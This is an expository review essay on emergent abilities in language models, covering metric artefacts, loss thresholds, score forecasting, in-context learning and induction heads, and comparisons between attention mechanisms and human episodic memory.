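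For MMLU and C-Eval, the team also measured the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and both began to show real improvement at about the same loss. The Brier score fell earlier as well, but they argue this was misleading. On four-option questions, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5. One that always gives each option a probability of 0.25 gets a better score, 0.75, although neither picks the correct answer more often than chance. Part of a smooth improvement may therefore come from a model spreading its probability more evenly. Du and colleagues suspect this explains LaMDA's smooth curves, where they estimate that only the largest model beat chance.

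Their result is a good reason to doubt that scoring explains every jump, but it is weaker for some tests than for others. They scored the maths problems by exact match and didn't try a smooth measure, so that threshold could still come from $p^n$. Above the threshold, scores climbed gradually rather than jumping. The figure of 2.2 also depends on the training text and how the models split it into tokens, so nobody can compare it directly with the loss levels in OpenAI's 2026 figures.

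A threshold in the loss also explains why abilities can appear to depend on size. With a fixed amount of training text, the loss is roughly

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $L_\infty$ is the loss of an infinitely large model trained on that text, and $N_0$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. If an ability appears once the loss falls below $\eta$, the model needs at least

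$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

parameters. When $\eta$ is only slightly above $L_\infty$, the required size becomes enormous, and when it is below $L_\infty$, no size is enough. A shortage of text could therefore put an ability permanently out of reach of larger models, even though the same models would gain it with more text.

### Sudden learning during training

Another way to look for abrupt change is to follow one model as it trains. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from many stages of training. The sizes ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and each was trained ten times from different random starting values. In one task, the model had to finish the second copy of a repeated string. All ten runs at each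 of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller models never did. In the runs they plotted, the probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. For most of the 143,000 training steps, saved copies were 1,000 steps apart.

They traced the change to attention heads, the parts of a network that control how much each token draws on each earlier one. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, some focused on the previous token and others on the token to copy. The team inserted the attention patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effect into a copy of the network saved just before the jump, which gave it most of the ability it was about to learn.

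A probability, like an exact-match score, might make a smooth change look sudden. A simpler experiment by Baherwani and colleagues avoids this problem by tracking the loss itself. They trained a small network on strings of 16 random bits followed by 16 more, each of which depended on three of the first 16. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly each time the network found which bits mattered for one of the outputs. When the team built in a bias towards the correct bits, the network learned smoothly and almost at once, so the hard part was finding those bits.

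These models are more than 400 times smaller than GPT-3 and their tasks are far simpler than an exam, but the results show that scoring is not the only possible cause of abrupt learning. They also fit Michaud's quantization model, in which a network learns many separate skills one by one.

Random variation between training runs makes it harder to compare models of different sizes. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that, on tasks where a model has to handle longer problems than it was trained on, runs differing only in their random seed fall into two clusters, one with high scores and one with low scores. By picking seeds, a researcher can get either a smooth curve or a sudden jump from the same experiment. Companies rarely train their largest model more than once, so they can't easily tell whether a jump came from the added size or from a lucky run. They could still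 predict how likely a model is to learn a task. In the Pythia experiments, larger models learned earlier on average and failed less often, although the moment of learning in any one run looked random.

### Can anyone predict a test score?

Scores on multiple-choice exams are hard to forecast, even though each answer comes directly from the model's probabilities. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) investigated why, using five families of open models and examining each step that turns a probability into a score. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the probability of the correct answer among everything the model could have written tracked training compute closely for about 90 percent of questions. When they measured that probability relative to the other answer options, the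 share fell to about 40 percent. Marking each answer as simply right or wrong lowered it further.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on how a model spreads probability over the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4. It gets the question right if it divides the remaining 0.6 evenly among the other three, but wrong if it puts all 0.6 on one of them. A forecaster would therefore also have to predict the probability of every wrong option on each question, because these effects don't cancel out on average. The Brier score is continuous but depends on the same probabilities, and using it did not restore predictability. This qualifies the 2023 paper's recommendation of continuous measures for forecasting, since a measure can be smooth and still hard to predict.

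Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple, were more optimistic. They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and found that on 12 common tests, a simple law predicted accuracy from compute when the ratio of text to parameters stayed the same:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

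Here $Q$ is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that chance counts as zero, $C$ is training compute, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted separately for each test. Krajewski and colleagues offer no theory for the formula, but the exact-match calculation gives one of the same form. Taking the logarithm of $p^n$ gives $-\ln Q = n \times (-\ln p)$, and $-\ln p$ is the loss on each token of the answer. If that loss falls towards zero as a power law, the share of exact matches follows the law they found.

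To see how this can look like a jump, suppose the right-hand side halves with each tenfold increase in compute. Accuracy then goes from 0.1 percent to 3, 18, 42 and 65 percent. Someone who saw only the first two scores might think the model was barely improving, but with the formula and precise enough measurements they could have predicted the rest.

The team fitted the law to smaller runs and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average, with errors ranging from 0.5 on the science test SciQ to 5.6 on GSM8K. Predicting the loss first and converting it into a score gave errors about three times as large as predicting accuracy directly from compute. They also cite a longer-range forecast by OpenAI, which extrapolated GPT-4's success rate on programming problems from models trained with up to 1,000 times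 less compute.

This is progress on forecasting, but the law cannot predict when a score that is now at chance will start to rise, which is the central question in the dispute. It can predict only how fast an ability will improve after it has appeared. Krajewski and colleagues excluded results less than five points above chance because they were too noisy to fit, and they warn that the law becomes reliable only past a level of compute that differs from test to test. The law also depends on the training text. When the team trained models only on C4, a collection of web pages, the models' scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance.

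Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found far less regularity when they re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related scores to loss. Only 18, or 39 percent, followed a simple curve. On the others, scores jumped, got worse as models improved, rose and fell, showed no trend or were too noisy to interpret. Small changes in the set-up could change the results substantially. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, gave an irregular curve in one study and a clean one in another, which used a different number of answer choices. Which of two training datasets looked better could depend on whether the researchers measured loss on web pages or on computer code.

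Some of this disorder may come from the experiments. Lourie and colleagues note that BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study only because the models' losses were too close together. The Apple team avoided many such problems by training every model the same way on the same mixture of text and discarding scores near chance. The team's law and the 39 percent can therefore both be right. A company that controls its own training can forecast many scores a short way ahead, but an outsider comparing models from different companies will do worse. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) adds that outsiders can also make errors because post-training can bring out hidden abilities to very different degrees, so models with similar training compute can vary widely.

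Work from 2026 has improved the forecasts without finding a universal law. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns to predict a model's future scores from its scores so far and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped formula, and it also worked on model families it had not trained on. But a method with a low average error could still predict poorly on the rare task where a model's score is about to rise above chance.

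The review *Small-Scale Experiments* (August 2026) concludes that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but can't eliminate it. It also cites evidence that loss tracks ability across changes in model size, design and how text is split into tokens, provided the training text stays the same. Companies keep changing their training text, so that condition rarely holds from one commercial model to the next.

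### Is an emergent ability new in kind?

Rylan Schaeffer, lead author of the 2023 paper, told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that bigger models perform better but that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". His experiments don't really test this. Suppose a model's accuracy on each digit of a sum rises smoothly from 80 to 99 percent. It might have memorised more sums, or gradually come to rely on a general method of carrying digits. The graph could look the same either way. To tell the difference, someone would have to test the model on unfamiliar problems, such as the fake arithmetics nostalgebraist suggested, or examine what happens inside the network.

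Wei and colleagues started from the physicist Philip Anderson's idea that enough changes in quantity can produce a change in quality. A jump in a test score doesn't establish a change in quality, because the model may only have learned what form of answer the test expects.

To complete the repeated-string task reliably, a model needs one kind of attention head to keep track of the previous token and another to copy the right one. Larger tasks could also depend on combining several parts. If a task requires ten independent skills and a model has each with probability 0.8, it has all ten only 11 percent of the time. The calculation is the same as for exact-match scoring, but here the all-or-nothing condition comes from the task itself, so giving partial credit would not help a model that lacks one essential skill do the task.

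When large models respond differently from small ones to the same method, that may be better evidence of a difference in kind than a change in their scores. Wei and colleagues describe an experiment in which training on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks, but made much larger ones better. Other researchers soon got a similar improvement from an 11-billion-parameter model of another design, so the contrast depended on the method as well as on size. If most emergent abilities are really in-context learning, as some researchers argue, we still need to explain how a model comes to learn from its prompt.

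## Does in-context learning come from scale?

OpenAI published scores for GPT-3 and seven smaller versions, and these show no threshold for in-context learning at 100 billion parameters. Many descriptions nevertheless treat in-context learning as something only large models can do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, puts its first appearance at around 100 billion parameters, which fits GPT-3 only if the smaller versions are left out.

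### Eight sizes of GPT-3

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. The models had much the same design and each was trained on 300 billion tokens, so size probably explains most of the differences between them. The team tested each model with no examples in the prompt, with one, and with as many as would fit, usually 10 to 100.

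LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, which a reader can guess only from the whole paragraph. WebQuestions asks factual questions without any text to look up the answers in. The models got these percentages right:

| Parameters | LAMBADA, no examples | LAMBADA, 15 examples | WebQuestions, no examples | WebQuestions, 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 42.7 | 22.0 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
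| 1.3 billion | 63.6 | 57.0 | 4.6 | 19.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 67.1 | 78.1 | 7.9 | 24.8 |
| 13 billion | 72.5 | 81.3 | 8.2 | 33.5 |
| 175 billion | 76.2 | 86.4 | 14.4 | 41.5 |

On LAMBADA, adding examples to the prompt lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 21 points but raised the 2.7-billion-parameter model's by 11, about as much as it raised GPT-3's. Brown and colleagues think the examples help mainly by showing that the answer is always a single word, and a model with far fewer than 100 billion parameters could evidently learn that from them.

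On WebQuestions, the gain from examples grew from 4 points for the smallest model to 27 for the largest. Brown and colleagues saw similar widening gaps on many tasks and suggested that larger models may be better at learning from context. But the examples multiplied the smallest model's score by 3.1 and the largest model's by 2.9, with no clear trend in between. Whether larger models gain more from examples therefore depends on whether the gain is measured as a difference or a ratio. The largest model may also have gained more points just because it had stored more facts, which the examples helped it to give in the expected form.

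An invented task gives better evidence of learning. The models had to recover a word with a random space or punctuation mark inserted between its letters, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". This kind of puzzle is unlikely to appear in training text, and GPT-3 solved only 8 percent without examples. With 100 examples it solved 67 percent, while smaller models did much worse, with 27 percent for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.1 percent for the smallest. But no model could recover words spelled backwards, even with 100 examples. That may be partly because they read text in tokens and don't see individual letters.

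### How an induction head continues a pattern

The best-understood mechanism for learning from a prompt is the induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a study from Anthropic, describe how it works together with another attention head in an earlier layer. Suppose a story has already mentioned the name "Dursley", which the model splits into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and it has just read "D" again:

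1. The head in the earlier layer has copied information about each token into the position after it. The position of "urs" therefore holds a record that the token before it was "D".
2. The induction head compares the current token, "D", with all these records.
3. It finds the match and attends to "urs".
4. It copies "urs", which makes the model give that token a higher probability of coming next.

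The same steps then produce "ley". This works even for a random string the model has never seen, because the heads don't need to have stored the phrase. The same steps can also lead to wrong predictions. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, models with induction heads did worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Copying names is far from learning a task, but some induction heads in a 13-billion-parameter model did more. One matched words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a color and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. On average, about 65 percent of its attention went to earlier lines with the same combination of categories. Olsson and colleagues picked these heads as examples,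 so we can't infer from them how much of in-context learning works this way.

### The abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. They followed 34 models through training. In most, the difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. Induction heads formed at the same time, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes, as one would expect if the mechanism needs heads in two layers.

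Two experiments on small models suggest that induction heads caused the improvement. In one, the researchers changed the network so that each position could also use information from the token before it, which lets a single layer form induction heads instead of the usual two. One-layer models then learned in context, and two-layer models started to do so earlier in training. In the other, the researchers removed individual heads from trained models. Removing induction heads from attention-only models eliminated almost all in-context learning.

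The evidence is weaker for normal models, which also have layers that process each token separately, and weakest for large ones. The team did no removal experiments on its largest models. It also had only about 15 saved copies of each, so the two changes could more easily coincide by chance. Networks might also learn to combine heads in many ways at this point, and induction heads might be only one result. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) identifies another type of head, function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. It finds that they are distinct from induction heads, although the two are correlated.

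Surprisingly, the difference stayed at about 0.4 for every model with more than one layer, from tiny ones to the one with 13 billion parameters. A 0.4 drop in loss means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability, on a geometric average. If in-context learning came from scale, we would expect the difference to grow with model size.

But the measure misses much of what larger models do. They predict better throughout the text, and most of their lead over smaller models appears within the first ten tokens. By the 50th token, a large model has already made good use of the context, and a further drop of 0.4 is probably harder to achieve from a lower starting point. The measure also averages over ordinary text, where recognising a repeated name matters far more than learning a letter puzzle. The result is therefore compatible with GPT-3's scores, though it does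 show that a basic form of in-context learning needs very little scale.

### Which data produce it?

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, looked for the cause of in-context learning in the training data. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, to label handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each sequence showed eight labelled characters and then an unlabelled one. A character's label never changed during training, so the network could memorise it. If the same character had already appeared in the sequence, the network could instead copy the label from there. To find out which it had learned to do, the researchers tested it on characters it had never seen, with new labels each time.

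The network learned from context only when the data had two properties. The data had to be bursty, meaning that a character often appeared several times in one sequence instead of being spread evenly. It also had to contain many kinds of character, each rare. Raising the number of kinds from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning. Ordinary text has both properties, since an unusual surname may appear many times in one article and not at all in thousands of others. In-context learning also improved when characters could have several labels, as words can have several meanings.

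Usually, a network that learned well from context remembered few labels. It did both well when the frequency of each character followed

$$p(x) \propto \frac{1}{x^{\alpha}}$$

where $x$ is the character's rank, with 1 for the most common, and $\alpha$ is close to 1. The network then memorised common characters and used the context for rare ones. Word frequencies in natural languages follow roughly the same rule, known as Zipf's law, again with an exponent near 1.

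The type of network mattered too. Chan and colleagues also trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a running summary. With the same number of parameters and data, these never did better than chance. But a post from Stanford AI Lab describes another artificial dataset on which recurrent networks did learn in context. Attention seems to make this kind of learning easier, but it isn't always necessary.

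*Contrast Matters* (2026) adds that burstiness is not enough without contrasting examples in the same context. Without them, a model may learn to copy labels indiscriminately.

### In-context learning can fade

In-context learning can also disappear with more training. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, ran similar experiments for up to 100 times as many steps. The ability appeared, peaked and then faded as the network came to rely on memorised labels, although its loss kept falling. Deeper networks lost the ability too, and one with 18 layers reached a lower peak than one with 12. Training on more kinds of character slowed the decline. A Zipf exponent of 1 delayed the decline, but with an exponent of 2 the ability never appeared. A penalty much like weight decay seemed to stop the fading.

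This challenges the assumption that a model keeps its abilities as long as its loss falls. It might also matter for small commercial models, since companies often overtrain them. But these networks could eventually memorise every label, because the labels were fixed and there were at most 12,800 kinds of character. Text keeps introducing new names, arguments and situations, so ignoring the context helps a language model's predictions much less. Singh and colleagues saw the same fading when they replaced the pictures with token representations from a language model, but they did not train on ordinary text.

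### Learning a task or recognising it

OpenAI's paper left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks or recognised familiar ones. According to Stanford AI Lab, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues argued for recognition in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). Their theory starts from the fact that documents tend to stay on one subject and keep one format. To predict the next word well, a model therefore has to infer what kind of document it is reading, which the theory calls a concept. It can treat a prompt in the same way:

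$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{concepts}} p(\text{answer} \mid \text{concept, prompt}) \; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})$$

Suppose a prompt pairs news stories with labels, and at first the task is equally likely to be sorting by topic or sorting by mood. If each example is four times as probable under sorting by topic, three examples make the odds 64 to 1 in favor of topic. The model then sorts the next story by topic, which it could already do before it saw the prompt. Xie and colleagues proved, in a simplified setting, that inferring the task this way works if the evidence in the examples outweighs the noise from putting unrelated examples next to each other.

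If the examples mainly identify the task, some of their answers could be wrong without doing much harm. Sewon Min and colleagues tested this on 26 datasets with 12 models, ranging from 774 million to 175 billion parameters. When they replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones from the same set of possible answers, accuracy barely fell and stayed much higher than with no examples. Accuracy fell much further, by up to 16 percentage points, when they replaced either the input sentences with unrelated ones or the answers with random English words. This supports nostalgebraist's complaint that prompting partly tests how well a model guesses the task.

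But Min's team used standard tests, with tasks that may well have been in GPT-3's training data. Stanford AI Lab also describes an experiment in which sports had to be labelled as animals and vegetables as sports. GPT-3 learned this unnatural rule almost perfectly from examples, and this time it did matter whether the answers in the examples were correct. Chan's networks likewise labelled characters that were not in their training data.

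*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) distinguishes retrieval from in-context learning by training a model on a fixed set of tasks. The model is retrieving if it can solve only new problems from those tasks, and learning in context if it can also solve a task outside the set. Stanford AI Lab replies that a model might handle a new task by combining familiar operations, such as copying and swapping. This is plausible, but it blurs the distinction, because people also learn new tasks largely by combining things they know. The reply also suggests why size might help, since a larger model has room for more concepts to recognise and combine.

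### Does in-context learning explain the emergent abilities?

Researchers who reported sudden jumps in ability in 2022 had usually put examples in their prompts. *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2024) tested which abilities remained without those examples. Its more than 1,000 experiments covered 20 models and 22 tasks, 14 of which earlier researchers had called emergent in GPT-3. Each model attempted the tasks with five examples and with none. Some models had been instruction-tuned, meaning post-trained on written instructions and suitable responses. Because this might teach a model to use in-context learning even without examples, the most important test used the original GPT-3, which had no instruction tuning, and gave it no examples.

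GPT-3 did no better than chance on nine tasks. It beat chance on another nine, but the scores of smaller models made this predictable. Only four tasks met the definition of emergence, and GPT-3 beat chance by less than five points on two of those. One of the other two tested grammar with nonsense words, and the other tested knowledge of Hinduism. Lu and colleagues conclude that supposed emergent abilities come from in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language, and are not evidence of emergent reasoning.

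Their experiments show that several famous jumps disappear when the prompt contains no examples, but the rest of the conclusion doesn't follow. A task can fail to be emergent because small models can already do part of it. The team classified five of the nine predictable tasks as requiring more than grammar, and judged that a model could answer at most 4 of 50 sampled questions on each from memory. One of the five, Social IQA, has questions about why people act as they do. GPT-3 beat chance on all five with no examples, so none of the three proposed explanations clearly accounts for its scores.

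The argument about instruction tuning is weaker. Lu and colleagues tested Flan-T5-large, a small instruction-tuned model, without examples and GPT-J, a larger base model, with examples. On 16 of 21 tasks, either both models did clearly better than chance or neither did. They take this as evidence that instruction tuning lets a model use in-context learning implicitly. But the results might also match because some tasks are easier than others, or because both models can reason a little.

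Even if in-context learning explains the jumps, it would not make new abilities predictable. Lu and colleagues call in-context learning predictable because small models show it to a lesser degree. But on the puzzle with symbols between letters, GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter version scored 27 percent and the full-size model scored 67 percent. A forecaster who knew only that in-context learning improves with size could not have predicted which puzzles the next model would solve. An ability is also still useful to users if the model needs five examples to show it.

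Lu and colleagues extend their conclusion to any model that makes up facts or needs careful prompting, including GPT-4, which they didn't test. These faults show that a model is unreliable, but they are weak evidence about how it gets other answers right. None of the 20 models they tested was a reasoning model. Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning, which changes a model's parameters, so the gains can't all come from examples in the prompt. Some skills gained this way wouldn't count as emergent either, since Lu and colleagues exclude tasks that a model was explicitly trained on, but they could still be reasoning. A reasoning model arguably learns in context from its own written steps, but a definition that broad would cover nearly everything a language model does with text.

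### Hundreds of examples

GPT-3's context window held 2,048 tokens, while some recent models accept millions. But hundreds of examples in a prompt often help no more than dozens, which suggests that models don't learn from a prompt as well as they learn in training. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy rose with the first examples, peaked and then declined. Beyond 900 examples it fell sharply, even in larger models, although a 14-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of a 7-billion-parameter one throughout.

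*AdapShot* (2026) reports a milder drop in accuracy. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 percent with 256 examples and 73 percent with 512. The best number of examples varied between models and tasks. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) also cites earlier studies in which the longest list of examples did not give the best result. One possible reason is that models often fail to use information in the middle of a long text.

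Training aimed at this weakness can help a great deal. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) describes a model given extra pretraining to learn from many examples. Its accuracy rose steadily from 8 examples to 1,024. Between 8 and 512 examples, it improved by more than 15 percent, compared with about 4.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and 1.8 percent for o3-mini, which got worse between 64 and 512. The comparison favours the model trained for this task. But o3-mini is a reasoning model, so learning to reason at length evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can use many examples well.

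### What size adds

The eight GPT-3 models differ mainly in size, so their scores are good evidence that size improves in-context learning. Chan and colleagues kept the network the same and changed the training data, and found that the data determined whether the network learned in context at all. Neither experiment varied both size and data, so we can't tell from them how much each contributed to GPT-3's ability. Most likely, attention and text-like data make in-context learning possible, even in very small networks, and size widens the range of tasks a model can learn this way. A larger model can match examples by features more abstract than exact wording, and it has more knowledge and skills to apply once it has identified the task.

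Those who expect a plateau predict that in-context learning will work only for tasks resembling the training text. The letter puzzle and the rule about sports and animals are evidence against a strict version of that claim, but a looser version has some support. Stanford AI Lab cites a study in which GPT-J did better at arithmetic with numbers that had appeared more often in its training text, so familiarity matters even when a model seems to follow a general rule. Further scaling will probably let models learn more tasks from a few examples, but it may not fix the decline with very long lists, where a change in training has so far helped more than making models larger.

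## Do large models have anything like human episodic memory?

To learn a task from its prompt, a model has to find and use information from earlier in that prompt. This looks a little like remembering, and several research groups have compared it with human episodic memory. Their results are relevant to whether scaling alone can produce such memory or whether it requires a separate system.

### What counts as remembering an event

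In 1972, the psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic memory, which ties an event to its time and setting, from general knowledge. He later added a sense of reliving the event to his definition. Tests of behaviour can't establish whether a machine has that sense, so researchers mostly test memory for the time and order of events. Some call what they find "episodic-like".

An episodic memory also has to outlast the event. People store experiences in the connections between brain cells and must retrieve them before they can think about them again. A language model might do something similar using its context window, its parameters or an external store. The context window holds the exact text of the current session, but only until the session ends. The parameters last, but they normally stop changing when training ends. An external store is a collection of documents or notes outside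 the network. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches this store and adds what it finds to the prompt.

### Attention that resembles human recall

In a free recall experiment, people study a list of words and then repeat as many as they can in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall another from nearby in the list, and more often a later word than an earlier one. An influential mathematical account, the contextual maintenance and retrieval model, explains both habits by a mental context that drifts as the list goes by:

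$$t_i = \rho\,t_{i-1} + \beta\,t_i^{\text{in}}$$

Here $t_i$ is the context after word $i$, $t_i^{\text{in}}$ is what that word adds to it, $\beta$ sets how fast the context drifts, and $\rho$ keeps the context's overall strength constant. Neighbouring words share much of their context, so recalling one brings back a context that also cues the others. A word enters the context only once it has appeared, so it becomes linked only to the words after it. With $\beta$ at 1, the equations produce the list in exact order. At 0.7, recall mostly moves forwards but sometimes skips a word, as it does in people.

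Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, showed that these recall equations have much the same structure as one type of induction circuit, the mechanism a model uses to continue a repeated pattern. In this type, one attention head finds where the current token appeared before, and a later head uses that position to find the token that followed. The recall equations use the drifting context in place of the position.

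The team then gave 12 models, including GPT-2, several sizes of Pythia, and three others with 7 or 8 billion parameters, a string of random tokens followed by the same string again. For each attention head, they measured how much attention went to the neighbours of a token's earlier copy, then adjusted four numbers in the recall equations to match. For the 20 heads that behaved most like induction heads, the average error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve that also had four adjustable numbers. The best-fitting values of $\beta$ were also in the range that psychologists find for people.

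To test whether these heads matter for ordinary text, Ji-An and colleagues removed the 10 percent that best fitted the recall equations. They measured learning from context as Olsson and colleagues had, by the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. Most models learned less from context after this removal than after losing the same number of random heads. The heads are evidently useful, but it is less clear that their resemblance to human recall is the reason. The team acknowledges that some other feature of the same heads could be responsible, and that the remaining heads may partly make up for the missing ones.

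Size made little difference to where these heads appeared. Pythia models of different sizes had them mostly in the middle and later layers, and the pattern developed even in a model with only 70 million parameters.

Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, tracked the same kind of attention through training. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million and 353 million parameters on 117 million tokens of Wikipedia. At intervals, they gave the models 500 common tokens in random order, followed by one token repeated from the middle of the list. After about 1,000 training steps, the smaller model had become roughly ten times as likely to continue with the token that came next in the list. Removing its strongest induction heads, about 5 percent of all heads, eliminated the effect.

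In the larger model, 12 percent of heads were induction heads, compared with 14 percent in the smaller one. Training on more text seems to have helped more than adding parameters. When Mistry and colleagues trained the small model on web pages, its induction heads were on average about three times as strong with 10 billion tokens as with 1 billion. But the larger model was only three times the size of the smaller one, so we can't infer much about models a thousand times larger.

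The study's title overstates its findings, since these models learned mainly to recite a list, which is a small part of remembering an event. In most induction heads, attention faded within two to four tokens of the match, while people's recall links items across a wide range of time scales. Attention also fell off gradually only in the forward direction.

### Which passage came first?

A person who has read a novel can often tell which of two passages came earlier. Pink, Vo and colleagues (2024) tested language models for this ability in *Assessing Episodic Memory in LLMs with Sequence Order Recall Tasks*. In their test, called SORT, a model sees two passages of 20 or 50 words from the same book and must say which came first, so guessing gives 50 percent. The team used nine books that had recently entered the public domain in the United States, to reduce the chance that the models had trained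 on them. Without access to the books, every model scored below 60 percent, so a general sense of how stories unfold is not enough to do well on the test.

For comparison, the team recruited 155 members of the website Goodreads who had finished Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* an average of 7.5 days earlier. These readers ordered 64 percent of the pairs of 50-word passages correctly. They got 76 percent right when the passages were more than 25,000 words apart, but did no better than chance when the gap was less than 4,000 words.

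The models did much better when the prompt included an excerpt containing both passages. These are the percentages they got right:

| Model | Parameters | Excerpts of 250 to 2,500 words | Excerpts of 10,000 or 20,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 56 | |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 77 | |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 93 | |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 92 | |
| Mistral v0.2 | 7 billion | 85 | 65 |
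| Mixtral | 8 × 7 billion | 89 | 56 |
| Mixtral | 8 × 22 billion | 95 | 79 |

The model scored 95 percent with the text available to it, whereas the readers had closed the book a week earlier, so its score doesn't show that it remembers better than people do.

A tenfold increase in size helped Llama 2 a great deal but didn't help Llama 3, and the small Llama 3 beat the large Llama 2. Whatever Meta changed between the two generations mattered more than size. On the long excerpts, the largest Mixtral model did best, but the middle-sized one did worse than the smallest model. In early trials, models without instruction tuning scored at chance. Pink and colleagues attribute this to the missing tuning, so SORT can't measure how much a base model's size contributes.

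The team also tested whether models could store the order of a book's passages in their parameters. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral further on the books, then gave them the test without any excerpt. Neither improved. Pink and colleagues conclude that the parameters of current models support general knowledge but not episodic memory. They may be right, but their training setup made order hard to learn. They split the books into 5,000-word chunks labelled only with the book's title, so only the story itself could indicate which of two passages from different chunks came first.

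An external store did little better. A standard search program split the books into passages of about 183 words and put the two best matches in the prompt, and accuracy was between 55 and 67 percent. The program listed the better match first, regardless of their order in the book. When it found the right passages and kept them in book order, the small Llama 3 scored about 90 percent. The store contained everything the model needed except the order of the passages, which is easy to add. A human memory also includes the place, who was there and much else about the occasion, and neither version of the search kept any of that.

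### Order memory across a whole novel

By 2026, models could process a complete novel in a single prompt. In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), Pink, Vo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters all of *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, about 93,000 tokens. They then questioned the models on 296 pairs of passages and compared the answers with those of 97 readers.

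The models made mistakes much as the readers did, scoring near chance on passages close together and at least 70 percent on passages far apart. The small model's accuracy did not differ significantly from the readers' at any distance, and the large model beat them only on passages 16,000 to 24,000 words apart. Matching the readers was a modest achievement, because the whole novel was still in the context window and a simple text search would have got every pair right.

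The models were not working out the order from the plot. When the researchers cut the novel into blocks of four sentences and shuffled them, accuracy barely changed. They looked for another mechanism and traced it in each model to a single attention head:

1. As the model reads, this head stores a signal with each token that reflects how far into the text the token came.
2. When a passage reappears in the question, the head attends to the original copy.
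3. It brings back the stored signal, and the model compares the signals of the two passages.

The team identified the signal using a text of 60,000 random nouns, so it can't depend on any story. The signal also tracked position in a transcript of a British parliamentary debate. Erasing it while the model read the question cut accuracy by 10 to 15 percent, to near chance on average. In the small model, making the signal 1.75 times as strong raised accuracy by up to 9 percent. An imprecise signal of this kind would explain why passages close together are hard to order.

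An untrained network showed little trace of the signal, so the models must have learned it. Nobody designed an attention head to keep time, and people who expect a lot from scale would predict that models learn such abilities on their own. But both sizes of Llama learned this one, and smaller experiments found a similar head in two other models with about 7 billion parameters. A larger model might use it better, though the evidence for that comes from a single range of distances.

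### Memory that ends with the session

Even a model that ordered every passage correctly might not be using episodic memory. Pink and colleagues argued in a 2024 study that a context window is closer to working memory, the small amount a person can keep in mind at once. Attention can reach every token in the window directly, whereas a person has to retrieve an old experience before attending to it. Longer contexts also take more computation and make models less accurate. People add to their memories for a lifetime without thinking more slowly as they do, so their memory must work differently.

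The same group's 2026 study is more favorable to the comparison. It treats the values a model computes and keeps while reading as the stored memory, and attention as retrieval. Both descriptions fit the mechanism, so this part of the dispute is largely about terminology.

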